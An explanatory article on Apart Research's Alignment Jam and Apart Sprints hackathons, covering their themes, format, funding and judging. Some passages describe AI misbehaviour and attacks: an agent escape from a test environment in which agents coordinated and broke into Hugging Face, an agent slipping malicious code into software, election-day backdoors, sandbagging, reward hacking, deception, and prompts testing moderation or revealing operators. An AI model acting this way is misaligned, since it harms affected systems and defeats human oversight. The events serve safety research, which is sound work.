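# Apart Research's Alignment Jam hackathons: history, format, judging and results

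## How the series began and how its themes changed

The Alignment Jams are weekend research hackathons on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. The nonprofit Apart Research has run them since September 2022 and now calls them Apart Sprints. Teams choose a question within the weekend's theme, run a small experiment or draft a proposal, and submit a short report, which judges score. Anyone may enter, with or without a background in the field.

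Esben Kran founded Apart and was its chief executive in the early years of the jams. Kran had earlier worked as a data scientist and researched brain–computer interfaces, according to Apart Research's *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, a 2023 funding application. By November 2025 Apart was calling Kran its previous chief executive. According to Apart Research's *About* page, by October 2026 the chief executive was Jaime Raldúa Veuthey, whose background was in robotics research and software engineering, and Kran sat on the board. Apart's own researchers now study harmful manipulation by advanced AI. The organisation also runs the Sprints and the Apart Fellowship, a longer programme in which selected teams develop weekend projects into papers.

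### The first jam, September 2022

The first Alignment Jam opened on 30 September 2022. Some accounts start the series six weeks later, with research on the insides of neural networks in November, and Kran's funding application also gives that month as the beginning. At the first event, entrants treated language models, the AI systems that generate text, as black boxes, without needing to look inside them. They typed in prompts, compared the answers and tried to work out how the model behaved and where it broke down. The idea came from a post by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who now also sits on Apart's board. He wanted people to investigate language models much as cognitive psychologists investigate human beings.

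The organisers were also testing the format. In *Black Box Investigation Research Hackathon* (2022), they wrote that they wanted to find out whether hackathons produce real research results and ideas, give participants research experience, and can bring large numbers of people into alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. If the weekend went well, they expected to repeat it with other research agendas.

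The subject suited a trial run. An organiser told a reader who asked about it that black-box work gives qualitative results very quickly, and that most people can contribute because the material is language. Entrants needed little more than a web browser because they could use the models through public websites, and Apart gave out credits for larger experiments.

Kran's *Results from the language model hackathon* (2022) shows what teams could produce in a weekend. Sabrina Zaki, Luke Ring and Aleks Baskakovs gave a model false statements such as "Eggs are vegan", surrounded by friendly small talk. An assistant told to be truthful did better than one told to be both truthful and agreeable. In two days, another team of four wrote 123 prompts asking for harmful advice and rated 115 of the replies dangerous. OpenAI's warning system flagged 22. The team had no systematic method for writing its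 prompts, so the gap between 115 and 22 doesn't measure the warning system's general error rate, but it was still a real finding about a product then in use.

The numbering of later events agrees with the September start. In the list of entries kept by Alignment Jam (2023), an entrant at the January 2023 event described a project as made for "Alignment jam #4". The January event was the fourth only if the count starts with the black-box weekend, followed by the November and December events.

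### Inside the models and back out, 2022–2023

The next hackathon, on 11–13 November 2022, was on interpretability, which is research that tries to explain why a neural network produces the outputs it does, usually by examining its inner workings. The organisers compared it to neuroscience and gave entrants starter code so they could spend the weekend on research instead of setting up tools (Alignment Jam, 2022). One team studied "backup heads" in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Backup heads are parts of the network that can take over a job when the parts that normally do it are switched off. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, who entered a different project that weekend with two teammates, is now a research advisor at Apart.

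The December hackathon was about AI testing. The organisers pointed people to testing tools and to papers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare AI systems. *Join the AI testing hackathon this Friday* (2022) also cited the November reports as encouragement and said they had impressed Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, given the time available.

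Nanda then spoke at the January 2023 jam, which began on the 20th and narrowed the November theme to mechanistic interpretability. This field aims to reverse-engineer a network by working out, step by step, what computation it performs. Entrants could study how a model carries out a specific task, or why it suddenly improves at something during training. Nanda had prepared a list of more than 200 research ideas for them to draw on. One team found a single neuron in a version of GPT-2 that tracks the word "an".

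A February event focused on scalable oversight, or how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. One way to study this is to have a non-expert question a capable but unreliable model and see whether the conversation leads to correct answers. In *Automated sandwiching and quantifying human-LLM cooperation* (2023), Sophia Pung and Gabriel Mukobi automated this set-up and tried two forms of oversight on 163 exam-style questions.

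The "ideathon" of 24–26 March 2023 was Apart's first non-technical event other than a retreat in Berkeley. Unlike the themes above, it required no work with a model. It covered AI governance, meaning the rules, institutions and agreements through which societies steer the development and use of AI. Teams wrote proposals in response to prepared cases about AI's effects on society. Richard Ngo, Otto Barten and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, helped write the cases, and Michael Aird of the think tank Rethink Priorities gave the opening talk. Apart returned to interpretability on 14–16 April, with Nanda again as speaker.

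For the rest of 2023, the hackathons focused more on measurement. At a jam on safety benchmarks, teams proposed ways to measure whether a model would fail badly after release, for instance by seeking power on its own or leaning towards unethical behaviour. GPT-4 had come out that spring, and the organisers argued that models this complex needed better checks. The November theme was evals, which are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do that matters for safety. The winning team recorded its meetings for the *HACKATHON* series of the podcast Into AI Safety. Its reading list included work on having language models write test questions for other language models, which can produce far more questions than people could write by hand.

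### What partners bring

Apart did most of the intellectual preparation for the early jams, with help from individual researchers like Nanda. Local groups valued this. Renan Araujo had hosted a governance event for an organisation that looks for AI safety talent among Brazilian students. In a comment on Kran's funding application, Araujo wrote that finding good questions, speakers and mentors would have been too much work for the organisation, and that Apart had removed that obstacle.

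Running a hackathon every month or two takes people and money, and Apart was small, reporting about four full-time staff in late 2025. Kran had already reported in 2023 that existing AI safety institutions had become partners in further hackathons. Some partnerships covered the whole cost of an event, and donations covered part of the remaining costs.

The Code Red Hackathon of 22–24 March 2024 was built around the needs of a partner, METR, a research group that tests whether AI agents could copy themselves or carry out research unaided. METR needed new test tasks, and entrants wrote them. *Join the AI evaluation tasks bounty hackathon* (2024) explains that METR already had a standard format for such tasks and had paid researchers bounties for new ones. According to Safe AI Lausanne, a local group that publicised the event, a task had to be worth at least 6 to 20 hours of a person's effort,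 produce an automatic score between 0 and 1, and contain no bugs or loopholes. Entrants also agreed to keep their tasks out of the text that companies use to train models, because a model trained on a test can pass it without having the ability it measures. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, introduced the weekend.

Looking back in November 2025, Apart Research described its work with METR as outsourcing, since METR received hundreds of tasks and could spot people to hire. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wanted outsiders to try its tools. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, co-organised an event and used the results in a report on the risks of many AI agents acting at once. A partner may provide the question, speakers, judges, money or several of these, and in return it gets early results and a chance to spot new researchers.

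Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended two grants totalling $130,050 for four hackathons. It described their content as small projects on AI alignment, without naming a specific research question.

The list of themes is an unreliable guide to what Apart itself considers most urgent. Its own researchers work on manipulation, which was only occasionally a Sprint theme, while other subjects were on the calendar partly because another organisation wanted to co-organise a Sprint on them.

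### Democracy, security and a new name, 2024

At the hackathon on 3–5 May 2024, entrants demonstrated risks that AI might pose to democratic institutions. The organisers wanted working demonstrations, which they thought would persuade decision-makers more readily than a general warning. Their suggestions included a language model with a hidden behaviour that activates on election day, and agents that skew opinion polls in favour of a policy. They also asked teams to suggest ways to counter the risks they demonstrated.

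An event on security evaluation followed at the end of the month. One group of entrants considered giving an AI model photographs from around the world to test how well it could infer the photographer's location. Because the events were only two weeks apart, most members of that group did not expect to take part intensively, according to AI Alignment and Rationality's *Session 13* (2024).

Its members still called the May events jams, though Apart was by then changing the name. There is no clear date for the switch. The November 2023 event was still an Alignment Jam. The April 2024 invitation to the democracy weekend called it a research hackathon, but the results went up on 14 June as "Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint" on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. On 18 July Kran edited the forum's description of Apart, and LessWrong's *Apart Research* page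 has since said that the organisation hosts "the Apart Sprints", so the new name was in use by July 2024 at the latest. The old name remained in some use. LessWrong's *Alignment Jam* page still collected a post from that August, and local organisers were calling their venues "jam sites" as late as September 2026.

### Tools and defences, 2025

The 2025 events drew more on companies and builders. Martian, a company that develops routers (programs that decide which of several AI models should answer a request), co-hosted an interpretability hackathon. Apart Research's *Apart x Martian Mechanistic Router Interpretability Hackathon* connects the subject to a broader hope that many specialised models working together might replace the race to build ever larger single ones. Apart also held events on AI control, which is research into keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to.

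A hackathon on forecasting the development of AI ran from 31 October to 2 November. On 21–23 November, Apart and BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, organised the Defensive Acceleration Hackathon. Apart said it was the largest AI safety hackathon so far. Defensive acceleration means speeding up technologies that protect people, as opposed to slowing down those that threaten them. The threats ranged from pandemics and cybercrime to powerful AI, according to *Defensive Acceleration Hackathon*, by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance.

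By this time Apart also described the purpose of the events differently. In its 2022 announcement, it had left open whether the untried format would produce research results, give participants experience or offer them a way into the field. In its November 2025 appeal for funds, it presented the weekends mainly as a way to select talent. Many people could take part, but only the strongest teams went on to longer programmes. Apart also cited speed as an advantage, saying it could start work on a new subject within weeks, even where few experts were available as mentors.

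### From manipulation to rogue agents, 2026

Apart's first hackathon of 2026, on 9–11 January, was about manipulation by AI systems, a subject Apart itself researches. Teams built benchmarks, detectors and countermeasures. *Hackathon sur la manipulation par l'IA* (2026), the invitation for a French-language site, listed the behaviours they could work on: flattering the user, deceiving people, deliberately underperforming on tests, collecting a reward without doing the task, and steering users through manipulative design. Apart planned the weekend with the organisers of a workshop at an AI safety conference in Paris, who invited the best teams to show posters there in February.

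Governance returned as a theme from 30 January to 1 February, in a much more technical form than at the 2023 ideathon, where teams wrote policy proposals. Teams now worked on tools that could make an international agreement on AI enforceable, such as ways to track the chips that train large models or to prove that a developer had run a safety test. The company Lucid Computing and the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute offered strong entrants a quicker route to a job or a fellowship, according to Apart Research's *The Technical AI Governance Challenge*.

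For the biosecurity event of 24–26 April, Apart worked with BlueDot Impact and the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026), in *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*, set out four tracks, or sub-themes:

- screening orders for synthetic DNA, where checks that look for similarity to known pathogens can miss variants designed with AI;
- early warning of pandemics from public health and environmental data;
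- software for biosecurity work, including tools that poorly funded institutions could use;
- safeguards for benchtop machines that can already print sequences as long as the genome of a small virus, but have no built-in screening.

Each track had its own sponsor, which also provided mentors and judges. The organisers turned down proposed tracks in which participants would have directly tested existing biosafety measures for weaknesses. Such work is poorly suited to an open event because a successful entry might show someone else how to do harm.

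The Global South AI Safety Hackathon of 19–21 June, unlike the others, focused as much on who took part as on a technical problem. Apart ran it with regional groups in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific. One of them, AI Safety México, said the aim was to build communities that could do meaningful research outside the field's usual centres in richer countries. The regions had some freedom to choose their own problems. In Johannesburg, for instance, AI Safety South Africa's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* invited policy or technical responses to the harms AI was most likely to cause in African settings.

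Apart and CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, based their sprint of 11–13 September 2026 on a real incident, as Schipper (2026) recounts from a judge's point of view in *Eight reports, one bar*. In July, a large number of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Participants had to turn the public evidence into response methods that defenders and regulators could use, according to allai.events' *AI Incident Response Sprint* (2026). Apart held the sprint about two months after the intrusion, which supports its claim to be quick.

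The Swarm Alignment Hackathon of 6–8 November drew on the same incident but focused on how the agents had worked together. About 1,200 of them had found a shared directory and turned it into a message board, and around 700 had taken part in the break-in, though nobody had told any agent to do this. METR's investigators counted more than 70,000 messages and files. Developers mostly test models one at a time, which would not reveal a plan that exists only across a group. Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026) therefore had tracks on containing agents, studying how groups of them organise, giving them identities they cannot simply change, and monitoring a whole population. The AI Alignment Foundation co-organised it in partnership with the company AE Studio.

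Apart's next event, the Agent Attribution Hackathon, will run online from 11 to 13 December 2026. Its co-organiser is Abarian, a research lab working on early warning of AI systems that escape human control. The event is about how someone responding to an attack can tell whether a person is steering the AI agent behind it. The response depends on the answer, because a human operator can be contacted or taken to court, but an agent acting alone cannot. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026) describes a recent UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent under loose government supervision tried to slip malicious code into other people's software. The contributor who caught it assumed that a hostile human was closely directing the agent.

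The organisers suggest using timing to tell whether an agent is acting alone or under human direction, since software that recognises AI-written text can't distinguish them when the AI writes the text in every case. An agent acting alone tends to act on a fixed schedule, while one under human direction acts after a message has come in and a person has had time to respond. The organisers also propose planting prompts that get an agent to reveal its operator. Teams can collect traces of real agents, simulate agents they already know to be autonomous or human-directed, or build a method for telling the two apart.

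## How a weekend runs, online and at local sites

People sign up for the December 2026 hackathon on Apart's website, free of charge. They give their name, email address and location, and can add a rough project idea and their experience with AI safety, from none to published work. Submissions are due by 11:59 PM on Sunday 13 December, "Anywhere on Earth", meaning before Sunday ends in the last time zone. In Berlin, that is 12:59 PM on Monday.

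### From the opening talk to the deadline

The early weekends were shorter. The interpretability hackathon of November 2022 opened at 6 PM Central European Time on Friday with an introduction and an expert talk. Participants formed teams, started work at 7:30 PM and had to submit by 2 PM on Sunday, 44 hours after the opening. Judges then had four hours before the award ceremony, where the winners presented their projects. The deadline fell at 5 AM in California, so anyone there who slept through Saturday night could not work on Sunday. Under the current rule, Californians can work until almost 4 AM on Monday, but judges can no longer pick winners on Sunday afternoon.

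The first jam, in September 2022, lasted 44 hours and opened with a talk by Ian McKenzie on tasks that language models get worse at as they grow larger. By January 2023 Apart was advertising 48-hour events, and teams at the June 2026 Global South hackathon also had 48 hours.

Kran has advised other organisers to keep hackathons to a weekend, because people with jobs stay away from longer events, expecting to lose to those who can work on weekdays. Kran also found that people given three weeks spend less time on a project than people given two days. Apart's few one-day events produced little beyond brainstorming. Teams often have no working code on Sunday morning, and some of them still win.

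Participants don't have to stay for the whole event. At the first jam they worked 17 hours on average, and one won a prize while also attending a retreat that weekend.

In November 2022 people could enter alone or in teams of up to six. The January 2023 announcement mentioned groups of two to six, but the December 2026 submission form requires only one named member. Apart has tried several ways of matching people who arrive without a team. Kran says it works best to have them post ideas online before the weekend and form teams around the ones they like, rather than to match them by background.

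Apart prepares starter code, reading and lists of possible projects. The materials for the early interpretability events included videos and notebooks, which are documents containing code that people can run in a web browser. Kran thinks good starter code should let a participant copy it, type two commands and have something worth submitting. Few people abuse this by submitting the template unchanged. The project ideas for November 2022 included reconstructing a network's input from its internal activity and studying how well people understand a model's explanations.

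Each team writes a report and submits it as a PDF. Apart provides a template, and Kran recommends putting everything a team needs to know into it, because participants spend most of the weekend working in that document. In June 2026 the report had to be four to eight pages. Teams in December 2026 upload it with a short summary, choose every track it fits and state whether they are interested in publishing. Code, slides and a recorded presentation are optional.

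### Half the chairs

Participants at the first jam met in GatherTown, a website where people move small figures around a virtual room and talk to whoever is nearby. The speaker presented in person at the only jam site, and the organisers shared the screen with GatherTown, which prevented them from recording the talk for people who joined later.

Only 15 of the 29 people who signed up took part. Just before the opening talks, Kran removed half of the virtual chairs, and the room felt much more personal. Kran thinks an overcrowded event is more fun than an empty one, so organisers should make the space slightly too small. Kran also regretted not walking from group to group in GatherTown and not always keeping a volunteer in the room, as an organiser would in a real building.

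GatherTown worked badly for questions and answers, so for the November event Apart moved the talks, the search for teammates and requests for help to Discord, a chat service, and kept GatherTown as a place to work. In January 2023 it also livestreamed the Friday session. In March the organisers promised in *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons* to record everything and share it with people who could not attend live.

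Participants first submitted their entries on itch.io, a site that hosts contests for makers of independent games. By mid-2023 Apart was running the hackathons on its own platform. Apart said in its 2023 funding application that this let it mark or withdraw projects with dangerous findings and discuss with the team how to proceed. It had dealt with two major cases by then.

### What a local host does

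At a jam site, people meet in person to take part in the same event as those online. Apart supplies the theme, speakers, starter materials, prizes and judging. The host finds the room, recruits participants and provides food. The first jam had one site and the second had three, in London, Aarhus and Tallinn. According to Apart Research, 15 local groups took part in the November 2025 defensive acceleration event. The Global South hackathon had 17 sites.

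Alignment Jam recorded where 14 entries came from at the January 2023 jam. Eight came from six sites: two each from London and Edinburgh, and one each from Budapest, Copenhagen, Oxford and Israel. The other six came from people online. Sites had grown by June 2026, when New Delhi alone accounted for 21 of the 216 entries. Around 130 of the 216 came from cities with a site, about the same share as in January 2023, though teams reported their own locations and some may have worked at home.

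Hosts disagree about how much work this leaves them. Erin Robertson, who hosted three of the hackathons in London, found them a good way to offer technical content without having to mentor or guide attendees much. A host in Budapest, whose group used the events to reach students new to AI safety, had to do more. Newcomers were too shy to ask questions on Discord, so the host recommends visiting each group about twice a day and helping people put their questions into words. Forty hours of unstructured work can also daunt beginners, so the host suggests milestones such as listing three to five ideas, presenting a proposal and reporting progress halfway through.

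Attendance is hard to predict, which makes it difficult to book a room or order lunch. About 13 people signed up for the first Budapest event and ten came. About 45 applied for the second, but only about half turned up.

Some sites hold their own closing presentations. For the November 2026 swarm event, Apart Research planned a separate round in Los Angeles, with short talks, an audience vote and an extra prize pool. Participants there also entered the same project in the global competition.

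### Hosting in Brazil and Bogotá

Renan Araujo's governance weekend drew about 30 people. Condor Camp organised it to test formats that might achieve the same effect as its usual camp at a lower cost. The weekend kept some former campers involved in AI safety. One of them, who had not been working on AI governance, led a team, won an honorary prize and used the project to get into a research fellowship.

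Araujo thought the model saved effort everywhere, because mentors and judges could concentrate on the best projects worldwide and each group didn't have to find its own mentors and judges. Araujo had more doubts about the quality of the reports, suspected that Apart might be putting too much weight on publishing them, and wanted someone with more technical knowledge to assess them. Kran replied that the judges had generally been pleasantly surprised, given the time available. Along with the endorsement, Araujo donated to Apart's 2023 appeal but limited the amount to $5,000, a tenth of the money Araujo had to give away.

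The organiser of the Bogotá site at the Global South hackathon has given a much fuller account. The organiser, a political scientist who had never been to a hackathon, started preparing six weeks ahead and rented a large house where participants from other cities could sleep. Of the 179 applicants, 33 came on the Friday. Six outside speakers gave talks around lunchtime, to avoid interrupting the teams, and stayed on as mentors. They included a former UN arms-embargo investigator and the co-author of Colombia's ethical framework for AI. Three more mentors helped online from Europe.

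The organiser had not planned for a national election on Sunday. Twenty-four people were still working that day, about 15 presented at a showcase at 8 PM, and 12 stayed until 5 AM to finish. Of the 33 participants, 25 submitted a total of 11 reports. Most had never done AI safety research, but the site earned four of the hackathon's 13 winning places and honourable mentions. The organiser believes this was the only site with expert mentors available all weekend. The mentors may have helped, as may the large pool of applicants, but 11 reports are too few to tell.

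The weekend cost about $3,430, or $104 per attendee. Seven meals and snacks cost $1,594, the house $528, and travel support $306. The organiser relied heavily on AI tools for the preparation and spent slightly more on them than on travel. Apart paid around $3,030 and AI Safety Colombia paid the rest. These figures exclude the organiser's time, which was unpaid.

The organiser offers the set-up as a playbook for other cities in the Global South and argues that the main limit was the lack of someone whose job is to keep people working between events, not a lack of talent or money. Since June the group has held a picnic, talked to participants one to one and posted opportunities in a WhatsApp chat every day, all on evenings and weekends around the organiser's full-time job. The organiser has a stake in the argument, because they are seeking funds to do this work full-time, but the Budapest host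 had reached a similar conclusion after finding that people who enjoy a hackathon don't usually sign up for the next course on their own.

### What a weekend costs and who pays

In 2023 Apart Research asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, to run five hackathons over six months, or $10,000 per event. Of this, $35,000 would go to a project manager, $10,000 to prizes, and $5,000 to marketing, software, travel and other costs. The two grants from Open Philanthropy come to more than three times as much per event, and Apart's later funding requests fall in between.

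| Source | Amount | Hackathons | Cost per hackathon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research, 2023 request | $50,000 | 5 | $10,000 |
| Open Philanthropy, two grants | $130,050 | 4 | about $32,500 |
| Apart Research, mid-2025 appeal | $50,000 | 3 | about $16,700 |
| Apart Research, November 2025 appeal | $12,500 | 1 | $12,500 |

The budgets probably cover different things. The 2023 request has no line for food or rooms at jam sites, and a separate grant was already supporting Apart's general operations. Open Philanthropy gives no breakdown, but its money seems to have reached local hosts. The Budapest host had a budget of $75 per person and served vegan food because Open Philanthropy, which also works on animal welfare, was funding the event. At $75 each, 100 people at jam sites would add $7,500 to the cost of a weekend. Apart later stopped giving hosts payment cards and advised them to apply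 for funding themselves, although it paid most of the Bogotá bill in 2026.

In November 2025, Apart expected that launching an event for at least 300 people would cost $12,500, or about $42 per person. It added that two or three times as many could join at little extra cost. In an earlier appeal, it put the cost at "as little as $30" per participant. These estimates, written for donors, cover only the cost of adding an event or a person to an existing organisation, and most participants are cheaper to serve online than in a rented house. If the other 16 sites of the Global South hackathon received as much from Apart as Bogotá did, the sites alone cost over $50,000.

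Partners also give teams computing power to run experiments on large models. Each team at a 2025 hackathon received $400 worth. At the December 2026 event, every participant gets $500 in credits from one of the four sponsors, Adaption, which sells tools for training models.

Sponsors of single events do not necessarily pay for the staff who organise them, and in 2025 Apart Research nearly ran out of money for staff. It announced that its funding would end in June and asked for $954,800 to cover a year. Salaries for the equivalent of eight full-time staff made up 73% of the budget. Apart needed at least $238,700 to keep its research and events going for three months, and with only $120,000 it would have had to cut all its programmes.

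In *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a donor who had once taken part in a hackathon asked whether Apart had lost major grants and why it had no reserve. Apart replied that few funders support its kind of community-building. It had felt confident of a new grant from one of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, because it had exceeded the requirements of its last one. But the fund was short of money and rejected the application because of the amount requested. Apart also said that Open Philanthropy had given less than Apart had hoped and had engaged little with its applications. Apart conceded that it had misjudged the Long-Term Future Fund's finances and could have started its fundraising campaign earlier.

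The campaign closed on 13 July 2025 with $619,921, about 65% of the goal, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — Total Funding Raised* (2026). Apart estimated that this was enough to last until the end of the year. It then announced plans for a larger Sprints team and more frequent events. In November it was asking for money again and had about half the staff it had budgeted for in the summer. In October 2026 it listed one Sprints Coordinator, Kamil Alaa, who had worked in research and development consulting.

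## How entries are judged and what winners receive

For the first jam, in September 2022, Apart planned presentations of under five minutes and a jury that would score each project from 1 to 10. The text of *Black Box Investigation Research Hackathon* mentions four criteria, but its table has five:

- alignment, which counted double: how well the team argued that its result would help keep large language models doing what people intend in the long run, and how much the field could learn from it;
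- AI psychology: whether the work could guide later studies of how models behave;
- novelty: whether the result was new and surprising;
- generality: whether the team had tested its idea on more than one or two prompts;
- reproducibility: whether other people could easily rerun the experiment and get the same result.

Alignment counted double, making up 20 of the 60 possible points. A clever study with no bearing on safety that scored 1 for alignment and 10 for each other criterion would get 42 points. A project that scored 10 for alignment and 6 for each other criterion would beat it with 44. The organisers suggested that a top score for generality might take a statistical test on more than 200 prompts, and that testing so broadly could also raise the score for reproducibility. The team that wrote prompts asking for harmful advice had only 123.

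### Entrants rate each other

In November 2022 Apart had entrants score each other's projects. The criteria were much the same, except that interpretability replaced AI psychology, and safety still counted double. Each person was assigned five projects to rate before they could choose others, so that people would not be selective.

When people choose which projects to rate, they tend to open those by friends or well-known researchers, so some entries collect many ratings and others none. They could also seek out a strong rival and give it an unfairly low rating. If the assignment was random, a rater assigned five of the other teams' 24 projects had only about a one in five chance of getting any particular one. Raters could still seek out a friend's or a rival's project once they had finished their five.

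Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon* lists 25 entries and 217 ratings. Each rating covered five criteria, so a figure of 1,085 ratings for that weekend counts each criterion score separately. One entry received no ratings. The other 24 averaged nine each, and most had between 7 and 14. Voting lasted three and a quarter hours, or 39 minutes for each of the five compulsory projects.

Peer rating worked much less well when few people voted. At the governance ideathon of March 2023, 47 projects received 68 ratings, an average of 1.4 each. Six projects tied for first place for relevance to the topic, each with a single five-star rating.

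### A worked example from January 2023

For the January 2023 jam, Alignment Jam specified a scale of one to five stars but gave no weights. *TraCR-Supported Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kran, ElliotJDavies and h6, compiled a program into a neural network and compared the result with a trained network. Four people rated the project.

| Criterion | Stars from four raters (maximum 20) | Average |
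|---|---|---|
| ML safety | 15 | 3.75 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 17 | 4.25 |
| Novelty | 18 | 4.5 |
| Generality | 12 | 3.0 |
| Reproducibility | 16 | 4.0 |

The plain average is (3.75 + 4.25 + 4.5 + 3.0 + 4.0) ÷ 5 = 3.9. The January rules had no weights, but if safety counted double, as it did in November, the average would be (2 × 3.75 + 4.25 + 4.5 + 3.0 + 4.0) ÷ 6 = 3.875. This is slightly lower because the project's safety score is below its plain average. With only four raters, one person giving five stars instead of three raises a criterion's average by half a star.

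An average of a few ratings is easily too high or too low by chance, so itch.io, which hosted the early jams, lowers the scores of entries with few ratings. It compares the number of ratings an entry received with the median, the number in the middle when all entries are in order. Entries at or above the median keep their scores. For the rest, the formula is:

adjusted score = raw score × √(ratings received ÷ median number of ratings)

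At the April 2023 interpretability hackathon, the median number of ratings per entry was four. The entry with the highest raw safety score, 4.333, had only three ratings, so its adjusted score was 4.333 × √(3 ÷ 4) = 3.753. Having one rating fewer than the median therefore moved it from first place for safety to third, behind two entries with a raw score of 4.000. The adjustment lowers the score of every entry with fewer ratings than the median, although more ratings might have raised its average.

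The adjustment did not affect Kran's project in January. It also did not change the scores of MatthewBaggins's *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, which had three ratings, so the median number of ratings at that event was at most three.

### When the judges disagreed with the entrants

Under the January rules, judges looked at the entrants' ratings but chose the top four themselves. The November results also include a judges' ranking of four projects, separate from the entrants' ratings.

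Entrants and judges could disagree considerably. With safety counted double, the entrants' clear favourite in November scored 3.81 out of 5 but was not among the judges' four choices. The judges' winner scored 3.31 and came fifth with the entrants. That gap is large, but the entrants' third to seventh places were within 0.04 of each other, so the ratings gave the judges little reason to prefer one of those projects over another.

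In January, lomichelle42's *Automated Identification of Potential Feature Neurons* proposed a three-step method for making neurons easier to interpret. The judges placed it third, although the entrants had ranked it 12th of 15 for safety. The entrants ranked Kran's project first for both safety and novelty, but its results show no placing by the judges.

The anonymous feedback to Kran and colleagues suggests what an expert could add. The judge had never seen anyone compare a compiled network with a learned one and thought it was a natural thing to try, but the team had hardly looked at how the learned network worked. The team had also concluded that attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text, seemed redundant in the first three layers. The judge pointed out that the team had seen only that those layers weren't obviously doing anything relevant, which is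 weaker evidence than switching them off and checking whether the network still works. Raters who had just spent a weekend on their own projects could easily miss this.

Two judges, Haydn Belfield and Kran, awarded the prizes in December 2022. When a reader of the results asked to see their judgements separately, one judge replied that they had ranked the entries independently and agreed on the top four and the honourable mention. With about 11 entries, two people picking five at random would choose the same five less than once in 200 tries. The judges evidently valued similar things, though they could also share blind spots.

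### Fewer criteria and appointed judges

By the democracy sprint of May 2024, a jury was choosing the winners. *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint* shows that judges signed their comments. Apart had also reduced the number of criteria. In a comment on Yixiong's *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective*, an account of a student event at Georgia Tech, Kran listed the three that Apart usually adapted: progress on the topic, effect on AI safety, and quality or reproducibility.

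At the Agent Security Hackathon, for example, judges considered whether they had learned anything from the report about detecting or preventing dangerous agents, and whether carrying out the project in full would make a world with superintelligent AI even slightly safer. The last criterion, on method, covered whether the results would hold beyond the cases in the report, which had earlier been a separate criterion. Kran advised other organisers to take great care over criteria because participants use them to decide what to work on.

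In 2026 Apart assigns reports to individual judges. Its rubric for the AI Incident Response Sprint in September has three scores from 1 to 5, according to Schipper, who judged there:

- impact potential and innovation: how much the project would matter if it worked;
- execution quality: how soundly the team did the work;
- presentation and clarity: how clearly the team wrote it up.

A 3 means solid hackathon work, the level Apart expects of a competent team in a weekend. A 5 means exceptional work, and Apart expects at most about 5 to 10% of projects to reach it on any one score. If judges weren't told this in advance, one might give a 5 to the best report in every batch while another gave none all year.

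Judges also write a critique, which Apart passes on to the team without the judge's name. Apart aims to send feedback to every team but can't do so if the assigned judge never files a review. It told judges to allow 20 to 30 minutes per report, including the critique. At that rate, reviewing all 234 entries once would take 78 to 117 hours. Split among 30 judges, that would be about eight reports each.

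The details still vary between events. For the biosecurity hackathon in April 2026, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues described a panel of more than 40 judges from biosecurity and AI safety organisations, who would score novelty, impact, rigour and clarity. Apart Research says judges at the December 2026 event will favour methods that catch signs of trouble before harm occurs, and tools that should still work on next year's agents, such as ones that watch for agents acquiring money, computing power or accounts.

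### One judge, eight reports

Schipper judged eight reports, reading seven in one long evening and the last the next day. The time estimate was about right. Schipper worried more about becoming stricter or more lenient along the way, or scoring a sloppy experiment higher because its report looked good.

Schipper therefore took four precautions before opening the reports. The simplest was to copy Apart's rubric word for word, because a paraphrase might gradually replace the original standard.

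Schipper also prepared questions to ask of every report and decided in advance which score each would affect. Schipper asked whether a stranger could use what the team had made, whether an outsider could check the main claim, whether the team had said what its work did not show, and whether it had read the primary sources or only the news coverage. The answers counted only towards execution. A complaint that a report was twice as long as necessary counted only towards presentation.

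Schipper set three upper limits on scores, based on the rubric's requirements. For example, Apart requires teams to acknowledge their limitations to get a 3 in execution, so Schipper would not give a 3 to a report that left them out, however good the rest was. Schipper could overrule a limit, but had to write down why.

Finally, Schipper wrote one sentence per project explaining what had earned its score and what had kept it from scoring higher. When a later report seemed to deserve the same score, Schipper could compare it with that sentence instead of relying on memory.

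Before submitting the scores, Schipper ran a 40-line script that compared the first four reports with the last four but could not change any scores.

| Score | First four reports | Last four reports | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact and innovation | 2.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Execution | 2.25 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| Presentation | 2.50 | 3.25 | 0.75 |

The presentation scores add up to 10 points for the first four reports and 13 for the last four. Schipper concluded that the standard for judging presentation had dropped by three quarters of a level, but the last four reports may have been clearer. A single badly written report near the start could produce most of the difference.

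Chance alone could easily produce this rise too. The eight presentation scores were 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Eight reports can be divided into a first and a second group of four in 70 ways, and in 18 of them the second group's average is at least 0.75 higher. So if Schipper's standard had stayed the same and the reports had come in random order, a rise this large would still appear about a quarter of the time, and a gap this large in either direction about half the time.

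Schipper went back to the four early reports and compared them with their sentences. Two of the scores still seemed right, but Schipper decided that the other two had been too harsh. This is weak evidence that the standard had moved, because Schipper already knew what the script had found and which reports came first. A better test would be to have a second judge read the same eight reports in reverse order. If that judge still found the same four reports clearer, the difference would probably lie in the reports.

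Schipper gave no 5s, which is also unsurprising with so few reports. Even if one project in ten deserved a 5 for presentation, a judge with eight reports would see no such project about 43% of the time.

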